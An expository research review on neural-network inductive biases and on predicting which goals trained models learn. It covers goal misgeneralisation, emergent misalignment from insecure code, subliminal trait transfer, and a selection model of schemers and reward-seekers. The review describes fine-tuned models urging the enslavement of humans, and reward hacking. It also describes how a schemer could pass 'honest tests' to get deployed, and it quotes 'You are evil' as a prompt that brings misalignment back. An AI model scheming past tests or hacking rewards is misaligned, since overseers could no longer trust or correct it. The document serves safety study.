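If the bias comes from the architecture, a network that fits its training data by luck should generalise too. Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested this with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. With few training examples, these networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. The researchers' explanation, now known as the *volume hypothesis*, is that among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up much more of the space than those that don't.

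*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found a flaw in Chiang and colleagues' comparison, which started gradient descent from unusually large weights. Large weights produce confident outputs, so once the network classifies the training examples correctly, the loss becomes tiny and the updates almost stop. Guess and check is unaffected, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant leaves a ReLU network's classifications unchanged.

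Peleg and Hein repeated the test with small image networks that had to tell the digit 0 from the digit 7 after seeing 16 images. They collected 2,000 fitting networks for each method:

| Method | Error on new images |
| --- | --- |
| Guess and check | 17.2% |
| Gradient descent, large starting weights | 16.4% |
| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 3.7% |

Random guessing would give an error of about 50 per cent, so the architecture accounts for most of the improvement over chance, but gradient descent cuts the remaining errors by more than three-quarters. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from networks that guess and check had found, it improved nearly all of them, even though they already fitted the training data perfectly.

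Making the networks wider helped gradient descent but made little difference to guess and check. Making them deeper usually hurt both, which suggests that the harm comes from the architecture. But *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, guess and check generalises better as depth increases. The effect of depth evidently depends on the kind of network and task.

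These experiments had to be very small because a random yes-or-no function fits n labels with probability 2^(−n), or about one in four billion for 32 labels. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 images with a method from statistical physics. Their program flips a few weights at a time instead of drawing each weight setting independently at random. It keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and steers away from the combinations it has found to be common. It therefore reaches the rare settings that fit all the training data, and the estimate shows which test accuracy is typical among them.

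Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and sorted images into ten classes. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing pictures. These are the error rates on new images for the smallest network:

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 71.5% | 41.3% | 68.3% | 41.2% |
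| 300 | 33.4% | 16.8% | 37.9% | 23.5% |
| 600 | 25.0% | 11.5% | 32.7% | 23.6% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. On MNIST it fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points. But the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the advantage grew when measured as a ratio of errors. On Fashion-MNIST it shrank by both measures. We can't tell from these figures whether random networks would ever catch up.

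### Why a random fit can generalise

Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) proved that random networks that fit their data can generalise if a much narrower network computes the true function. Madhow and Wang (2026) explain the idea in *Deep lifts*. A wide network can contain a narrow one in a vast number of ways, each a different setting of the weights that computes the same function.

For example, suppose the narrow network has 10 units in each layer and the wide one has 1,000. Ten units in each layer of the wide network can copy the narrow network if their weights from the other 990 are zero. That fixes the weights into those ten units, about 10,000 of the million weights between two layers. The rest can take any value without affecting the copy's output.

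If each weight has 16 possible values, fixing one weight takes 4 bits and fixing 10,000 takes 40,000 bits. For one such layer, a random draw therefore computes the true function with probability at least about 2^(−40,000). Guess and check would need at most about 2^40,000 draws to find it, so in effect it chooses from a family of that size, although the layer has 2^4,000,000 possible settings. When a learner makes no training errors, its error on new data is at most about ln|F| / n, where |F| is the size of the family and n is the number of examples. By this bound, about 280,000 examples are enough for an error of 10 per cent, compared with 28 million if the family included every possible setting.

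This version requires weights to come from a limited set of values. If weights can be any real number, the chance that 9,900 of them are exactly zero is zero. Madhow and Wang extend the proof to real-valued weights by showing that the hidden network still works when all its weights are slightly off. Their version covers networks of any depth and tolerates some wrong training labels.

The proof doesn't explain all the experimental results. Its guarantee weakens as the wide network gets wider, whereas gradient descent does better with width. The proof also assumes that a small network computes the true function, which is a claim about the data that no architecture can guarantee.

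### Whether "simplicity" names one thing

Each of these studies measures simplicity differently. Valle Pérez and colleagues mostly use compressibility, and the 2019 follow-up uses entropy, which is low when a function gives nearly all inputs the same answer. Buzaglo and colleagues count the units in a layer. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, count how many input bits one must flip to change a network's answer. They prove that for wide random ReLU networks with n input bits, the nearest input with a different answer is on average at least √(n / (2π ln n)) flips away. For 1,000 bits that is at least about five flips, whereas one flip is almost always enough for a function drawn uniformly.

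These measures can disagree. The parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1. A one-line program computes it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But flipping any single bit changes the output, so no function is more complex by De Palma and colleagues' measure. Entropy and description length can also disagree. With seven input bits, a function that outputs 1 for ten arbitrary inputs out of the 128 possible has low entropy, but listing those ten takes about 48 bits. A function that copies one input bit has the highest possible entropy, but identifying that bit takes only about three bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their measures correlated with one another but detected different regularities, and they left open which measure best describes real data.

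Jacot links two of the candidates, the size of a network's weights and the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), his paper *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds for residual networks, in which each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. The 2026 paper argues for a similar link between small weights and Kolmogorov complexity. Both links apply to a trained network only if training keeps its weights close to the smallest that can compute its function.

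Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, think the word "simplicity" misleads. In classical learning theory, a learner restricted to a simple *family* of functions provably does about as well on new data as on its training data. A family is simple in this sense if it can't fit arbitrary labels, however complicated its members are, as with the family of cubics built around x³ − 4x². Explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the *individual function* that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects this property to success on new data. They think that calling it simplicity makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor.

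The Occam bound that Goldblum and colleagues use is not such a theorem. It gives a better guarantee to a function with a shorter program only when the prior favours short programs, and it holds for any prior fixed in advance, including one that favours long programs. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about a related group of bounds, which are useful only if the functions that fit the data are likely under the chosen prior.

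Their criticism applies less strongly to the seven-input experiments. Mingard and colleagues weakened a bias they had measured and saw errors increase on targets that were simple by the same measure. That is good evidence of cause and effect, whatever one calls the property. For photographs, they switched to another measure, the density of boundaries between classes, and had to rely on the similarity of the results. Nor is it known why real data should have the property. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that people may be partly responsible, since they decide what to record and how to sort it into datasets.

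### Transformers and pretrained models

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) examined untrained networks in *Neural Redshift* and found that a network's preference for simple functions depends on components such as ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer. Transformers get their preference for simplicity from these components too, which fits Goldblum and colleagues' finding that untrained GPT-2 networks prefer repetitive sequences. Networks built with other components can be made to prefer functions of almost any chosen complexity.

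For a large language model, the bias of random weights matters mainly at the start of pretraining. Fine-tuning begins from the pretrained weights and usually changes them only a little, so pretraining determines its prior. A behaviour that random weights would almost never produce, such as answering politely in French, may already be common in the pretrained model.

Nobody can measure that prior by drawing random weights until a network fits trillions of words. Even with 600 images, some of Pakman and colleagues' runs took more than 600 hours. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the initial preference for simplicity. They think gradient descent probably lets networks learn useful internal features, a process that researchers don't yet understand well.

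### From functions to goals

A version of the maze example for the seven-input network shows what the network's bias can settle. Let the first input bit mean "this way leads to a door", the second "this way leads to something red", and the output "go this way". Suppose the training set contains the 64 inputs on which the two bits agree, each labelled with their shared value. Then 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training set. The network's bias makes nearly all of them very unlikely, because they give patternless answers on the other 64 inputs. The simple functions that remain include "go if there is a door" and "go if there is something red".

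The bias doesn't favour either of those two functions. The starting weights on both inputs come from the same distribution, so random draws produce the two functions equally often. Ordinary gradient descent keeps them equally likely, since swapping the two inputs leaves the training set unchanged. In a network that processes images, colour and shape are not interchangeable, so the bias may favour one of them, but we can't tell which from a general preference for simplicity. Pretraining can also make one function more likely than the other. A model trained on many descriptions of people leaving rooms has probably learned more about heading for doors than about heading for red things.

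One proposal is to forecast scheming by counting weight settings instead of functions. This is a clear improvement, because it correctly predicts that networks that fit their data usually do better than chance on new inputs. But in Peleg and Hein's test, it would have predicted an error of 17.2 per cent, while gradient descent achieved 3.7 per cent. Even an accurate count of the weight settings that lead to scheming could therefore be a poor forecast of what training produces.

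In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose present a way to estimate how much of the weight space around a trained network behaves as that network does. They report that this volume shrinks during training and is smaller for networks that overfit than for networks that generalise. They also suggest measuring the share of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, which would take the optimiser into account. That measurement would be more relevant to forecasting which goals a network will learn.

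## Which goals and traits models learn when training allows several

A network that processes images or text, unlike the seven-input network, may favour one goal over another when both fit the training data. Researchers have tested this by building training sets that fit several goals and checking which goal the model learns.

### Coins, corners and colours

Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2022, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that always went right would earn the same reward as one that sought the coin.

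When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It picked up many coins that happened to lie in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent, and the agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

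A goal of reaching the wall would also explain this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which suggests that its goal was to move right. Their training method also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The same training run had therefore produced two different objectives, moving right for the agent and reaching the wall for the critic, and neither was to get the coin.

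When the coin's position was random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Shah and colleagues found that even varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. By the equal-odds result, training can favour one goal over the other only through levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

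Some unintended goals take more evidence to remove. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Agents that had always found the cheese in the top right corner kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position during training didn't stop agents from relying on location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region near the corner. This is probably because an agent that heads for the corner still passes close to most of the cheese, so each maze is weak evidence against that goal.

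In a third game, which resembles the example of the red doors, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so this network was biased towards colour over shape. A different network, or different pictures, could produce a bias towards shape.

### Insecure code

Fine-tuning a language model can be just as ambiguous, but the prior then comes from the pretrained model. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code. Each reply contained an undisclosed security flaw, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). These data fit both a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise normal and a model that is malicious in general.

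The fine-tuned model sometimes behaved like the second kind. It said that AIs should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts, and in another answer it suggested poisoning an annoying husband. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on selected questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

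They also trained several other models for comparison, which The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes:

- A model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment.
- A model trained on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it for educational purposes, showed none either.
- A model that saw insecure code only when the request contained a trigger became misaligned only when the trigger was present.
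- Models trained on 500 distinct examples showed little misalignment compared with models trained on 6,000.

The educational version is the most informative because the assistant's replies were identical to those in the main experiment, so the flawed code alone can't explain the result. A helpful assistant would write that code for a teacher who asked for it, but would not secretly give it to a customer who hadn't asked for it.

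Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" model, which they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often but gave more malicious answers to innocent questions, so its training had not simply removed its safeguards.

### Forcing the narrow solution

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why training produces the general solution when the narrow one also fits the data. They did this by training a model to be harmful in only one domain. They mostly used subtly wrong medical advice, which produces more misalignment than insecure code. After ordinary fine-tuning on this advice, a model gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40 per cent of the time.

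Their first idea was to mix the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects. This failed, because the model either became generally misaligned or learned little of the bad advice. They then added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside medicine:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL(original model, fine-tuned model)

KL divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, in this case the two models' next-token probabilities on other subjects. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the network can represent the narrow solution, in which only its medical advice is bad, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

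To compare the two solutions, the team scaled each set of weight changes up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss with smaller changes, which is what they mean by "more efficient". To test stability, they replaced each weight change x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise at right angles to x. As ε grew, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution. When they started from the narrow solution and trained on without the penalty, the model drifted back to general misalignment.

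One plausible explanation is that the narrow solution needs a test for whether the question is medical, which the general solution can do without. If that test sometimes fails, the model gives sound advice where the training data contain bad advice. This can add a lot to the training loss, since giving the next token in the training data a probability of 1/1,000 adds about ten bits, compared with one bit for a probability of ½.

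The result also qualifies the equal-odds argument. With limited changes to the weights, the generally misaligned solutions that training reached fit the medical data better than the narrow ones did, even though the data contained only medical advice. A perfect version of the narrow solution would fit as well as the general one, and the data could then not favour either.

Training on different harmful datasets seems to produce the same general misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found a single direction in a model's internal activity that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. Removing it made models' answers aligned again, whether they had been trained on insecure code, bad medical advice or bad advice on extreme sports. This direction also affected predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than a direction for misbehaving only in the trained domain did, so pretraining may have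 made "generally bad" an easy concept to reuse. The team did no pretraining experiments to check this. They acknowledge that their measures of efficiency and stability lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they haven't tested whether these measures can predict how a model will generalise.

### What experts expected

Before publishing, Betley's team asked researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible results. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones, according to a post by the team that Boing Boing (2025) reproduced. The respondents did not know which results were real, which guards against hindsight. They rated the real ones highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment* reports that after publication, a number of people on Twitter claimed they had expected the results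 all along.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes this in its abstract as a pre-registered survey of experts that failed to predict the result, and takes the failure as a sign of how poorly researchers understand inductive biases. That is fair for this result, but we can't use the survey to estimate how often experts are wrong about fine-tuning in general. The experts rated their surprise rather than giving probabilities, and the team asked about a result that had already surprised them.

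The result was also partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. From these recordings they could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning, so at least part of the pattern was already present in the starting model.

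### How broad the effect is

The effect varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models they trained on insecure code, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports a clear effect in the four large models it compared with versions trained on secure code. Soligo and colleagues, by contrast, found misalignment in every model they tried, none larger than 32 billion parameters. Their training data probably explain much of this difference. Medical advice is much closer than code to the advice many of the test questions ask for, so their models had less far to generalise.

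Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models learn to write insecure code before they become measurably misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 per cent of this skill by step 8 of 40 and was still as aligned as a version trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. However, they counted a model as safe if its difference from the secure-code version was not statistically significant, so they could have missed a low rate of misalignment.

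Tests for emergent misalignment count some answers that aren't misaligned. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a small model that, after training on fantasy stories, answered a serious question about scuba diving in the style of a story. The standard automated judge marked this answer as misaligned. Another model wrongly said it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, apparently out of ignorance. When the researchers told the judge to disregard answers that merely carried over the training topic, the measured rates of misalignment fell.

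Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark to deal with such problems. It measures eight kinds of behaviour separately, from deception to hatred of humans, and leaves out questions about the training data's subject. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with harmless replies. The comparison models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, which supports the view that the effect is real. But models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in different ways, so it is too simple to say that they had all acquired one evil goal.

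Surface features of the data also matter. A few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes most of this effect to differences in reply length. With the lengths evened out, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Other experiments suggest that standard tests can miss misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on models trained on a mix of insecure code and examples of a helpful and harmless assistant. The models looked aligned on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding, and they did so more often when the mix contained more insecure code. The good examples had taught the models to behave well in some contexts but had not removed the misalignment.

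### Traits that pass through numbers

In all these experiments, a person who read the training data could at least see that something was wrong with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can also acquire a trait from data that look entirely unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

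1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On some unrelated inputs, the teacher's outputs have then changed by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its weights move by

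ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The inner product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's outputs on those inputs haven't changed at all. If Δ was itself a small gradient step towards loving cats, the student also moves towards loving cats, whatever the inputs are about.

The theorem requires the two models to start from the same, or very nearly the same, weights. It also covers only the student's first step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses. Later steps may move the student in a different direction, particularly if the teacher has moved far from the starting point.

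Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps. Their network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, on average, although it had trained on none.

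The student's updates were almost at right angles to those that would have taught it digits directly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But the small overlap was positive on most steps and added up. When the researchers removed the overlapping part of each update, accuracy fell to chance, 10 per cent, though the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before.

Transfer between models does not require shared starting weights, according to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Cloud and colleagues had seen no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that it might. Tang and colleagues trained students on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives their results for Pythia models, mostly with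 160 million parameters. The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the animal.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

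Some of the preference transfers even when the models share neither starting weights nor data order, but far less. Students built on the same model as their teacher had a consistent advantage only when they learned from the teacher's numbers, not when they learned from its full next-token probabilities.

The same numbers can also affect students differently. Tang and colleagues took copies of a model from various points in its pretraining and trained them on numbers generated by one teacher. Copies from late in pretraining generally picked up much more of the teacher's preference for an animal than early copies did. The numbers do carry information about the teacher, since in some Pythia models the frequency of each number was enough to pass on 40 to 92 per cent of the effect. But how much of the preference a student acquires also depends on the student's own network, so inspecting a dataset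 is not enough to determine what it will instil.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it only with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and only for some matrix sizes. It also depended on context, with one student naming wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 19.9 per cent under a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model, so it isn't purely a product of LoRA. But their detailed experiments used very small models and harmless preferences, and their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came with some damage to the student's general language ability.

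### Same fine-tuning, different prior

A more direct test of the prior is to change it and keep the later training fixed. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in what they read about AI. One had the ordinary web text, one had that text with most discussion of AI removed, and two had extra synthetic documents, making up about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often each model chose the misaligned one:

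| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The covered scenarios are a weak test of whether the model had learned a general tendency, since each had nearly 3,000 documents about similar situations. The fall from 40 to 6 per cent on the other scenarios is better evidence that it had.

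All four models then went through identical post-training. With a system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, so a bad prior does not necessarily persist through post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise.

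Changing the prompt during fine-tuning can have a similarly large effect. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait while they train on the flawed data, and remove it after training. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. The instruction makes the flawed replies more probable, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction.

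Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that the training prompt can affect which of two traits a model learns from the same data. Their training replies were both playful and brief. When the training prompts included an instruction to be brief, the model's later replies were almost as playful as after normal training but hardly any briefer than before training.

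A prompt can still bring out the unwanted trait after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on insecure code with a prompt that described the model as malicious and evil. The model behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and even "You write insecure code" did so to some degree.

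### Whether the bias favours intended goals

Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning favours networks that generalise the way humans want does not hold in CoinRun, or in large models trained on insecure code. But training does not pick goals arbitrarily either. Almost every function that fits the insecure-code data replies to "I'm bored" with gibberish, whereas the fine-tuned models mostly gave ordinary answers and sometimes played a stereotypical villain, a character common in human writing. Training favours behaviour that the starting network can reach with small changes. Developers may or may not want that behaviour, and Tice and colleagues' results suggest that they can influence it.

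These experiments can't show how often training goes wrong in practice, because the researchers made the data ambiguous on purpose and striking results are more likely to be published. The researchers could detect only the goals they thought to test for, so learned goals in general may be less familiar than the ones they found.

The results are even weaker evidence about scheming. A model that gives malicious answers one time in five has a bad tendency, but it is hardly pursuing a plan. Soligo and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as obvious, non-agentic and non-deceptive, and worry more about generalisations that nobody has noticed yet. A scheming model could pass all the tests in these experiments, as well as Thorstad's.

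## How to predict a learned objective within these limits

When several goals fit the training data, the starting network helps determine which one a model learns. A forecast therefore needs a prior over motivations as well as an account of which motivations training strengthens. Without the prior, a forecaster could not choose between motivations that earn the same reward.

### The behavioral selection model

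Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, combine the two. They start from cognitive patterns, their term for computations inside a model that influence its actions. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence on the model's behaviour. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the model predicts will lead to some outcome. The outcome can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening bracket, so a model can have motivations without a long-term plan.

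To work out which motivations training selects, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases its code passes plus a score from a reward model, which is another network that grades its work. In simplified form, the graph runs:

actions → tests passed and grader's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-run consequences

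Deployment is the period when people use the model. The arrow from reward to influence represents the training algorithm, which strengthens the patterns that produce highly rewarded actions.

A forecaster places a possible objective X on this graph and asks whether a model that competently pursued X would also earn reward. X doesn't have to cause reward, since a schemer that wants paperclips also has a reason to pass tests. The answer can depend on how the model pursues X. Suppose a model wants a high reward number to appear in the log files. Training strengthens that motivation if the model gets the number by passing tests, but not if it edits the log without changing the reward used in training.

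### Motivations that earn the most reward

Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that selection favours most strongly in this graph. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that closely causes it, such as reward. Schemers want a consequence of that influence, such as paperclips. The third kind is a "kludge", a mixture of narrow motivations that together produce the most rewarded behaviour. For example, a coding agent might want to pass tests and please the grader, and also exploit faulty tests when it finds them.

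All three behave alike in training, but they could behave very differently afterwards. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a fitness-seeker to keep doing roughly what training would reward, and a schemer to try to gain long-term power. A kludge's behaviour depends on what is in the mixture, and may stay close to what it was in training.

A model with a kludge of narrow motivations does badly on unfamiliar tasks, because none of those motivations fit. If the model still knows what would earn reward on such tasks, training strengthens more general motivations, such as reward-seeking. But developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one narrow motivation for each could be enough.

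If the reward is flawed, a model with the motivation that developers intend gets less than the maximum reward. For example, when a test case is wrong, a model whose objective is to write correct code gets less reward than one whose objective is to pass the tests. Developers can correct the tests or change the training instructions to match what the tests reward, as in inoculation prompting.

Developers also select models by testing them before release. In one test, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an "honest test", developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, and the developers then try to train the tendency out of it. A schemer aims to be deployed, so it has a reason to refuse. The test therefore removes reward-seekers but may leave schemers in place, unless developers can identify them another way.

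### What goes into the prior

Mallen and Shlegeris use "implicit priors" as a catch-all for influences other than selection by behaviour. They list several:

- Pretraining makes some behaviour common before reinforcement learning starts.
- One general motivation, such as reward-seeking or scheming, may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones.
- Many different long-term goals lead to scheming, so counting arguments favour it over fitness-seeking.
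- A bias toward fast computation favours fitness-seekers over schemers, which have extra reasoning to do, and may favour narrow habits over both.
- A schemer that only ever pursues reward during training may lose the unused parts of its motivation and turn into a reward-seeker.
- Developers can make the intended motivation prominent, for example by training the model on a description of it.

The items on the list are unweighted, and they conflict. A commenter on the post objected that counting arguments are invalid unless they are based on the neural network's own prior. The objection is right, because the number of scheming goals affects the odds only in combination with their average prior. Another commenter argued that speed isn't really a prior, because slowness should count against a pattern only if it lowers reward. The reply was that this is true of some speed effects, such as a penalty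 on long answers, but that a transformer's depth limits its serial computation whatever the reward. A forecaster has to avoid counting the same disadvantage in both the prior and the account of selection.

### A toy calculation

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose motivation A leads to rewarded behaviour in 99 per cent of episodes and motivation B in 95 per cent. If we treat training as Bayesian updating on rewarded behaviour, then after n rewarded episodes

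log₂(odds of A to B) = log₂(prior odds) + n × log₂(0.99/0.95)

The last factor is about 0.06, so A gains 0.06 bits on B per episode. If A starts 10 bits behind B, which makes it 1,024 times less probable, the two become equally probable after about 170 episodes. After about 340, A is roughly 1,000 times more probable than B.

If A and B always lead to the same behaviour in training, the factor is log₂(1) = 0 and A stays 10 bits behind. If they lead to different behaviour in only one episode in a thousand, with the same 99 and 95 per cent rates in those episodes, A needs about 170,000 episodes to catch up.

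Yue and colleagues' 450-step training run produced 460,800 rewards. At 0.06 bits each, these would shift the odds by more than 27,000 bits if the calculation is taken literally. Selection would then outweigh any plausible prior, and priors would matter only when two motivations earned almost exactly the same reward.

In real training, a model may never try some behaviours that would earn reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning various kinds of reward hacking, meaning ways to earn reward that the developers didn't intend, because the models never happened to try them.

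### Where gradient descent departs from the calculation

In the Bayesian calculation, A gains the same number of bits per episode however rare it is. A model in reinforcement learning learns only from what it tries. Suppose it acts on A with probability p and on B otherwise, and its average rewards are r_A and r_B. Its expected reward is p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B. If training adjusts the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)) by following the gradient of expected reward, then z changes at a rate proportional to

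p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

At even odds, p(1 − p) is 0.25. When the odds against A are 1,024 to 1, it is about 0.001, so A catches up about 256 times more slowly. In this simplified version, A spends roughly half of the time it needs to reach even odds on the first of the 10 bits. A real run might end before then, or might never sample A's behaviour.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it tries at the start. Early penalties can also have lasting effects. In an example from Mallen and Shlegeris, training penalises a model a few times for a crude reward hack, and the model then never tries a subtler version that would have earned more reward.

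The fixed rates of 99 and 95 per cent are also unrealistic, because models get better with practice. *Physics of RL* (2026) presents a more elaborate toy model that includes this improvement. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about how to earn reward and those that don't. Each kind has its own success rate, which rises with practice, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. A motivation can therefore win because it earns more reward at the start or because its success rate rises faster.

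The main prediction of *Physics of RL* is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because reasoning about the grader can help in every environment, while a trick learned in one may be useless in the next. In the toy model, reward-seeking needs more environments to become dominant when it is rarer at the start, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot. These results assume that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average, that it carries over between environments at least as well as local skills do, and that the extra reasoning has no downside. The post proposes experiments on small, purpose-built models to check whether real training follows equations like the toy model's.

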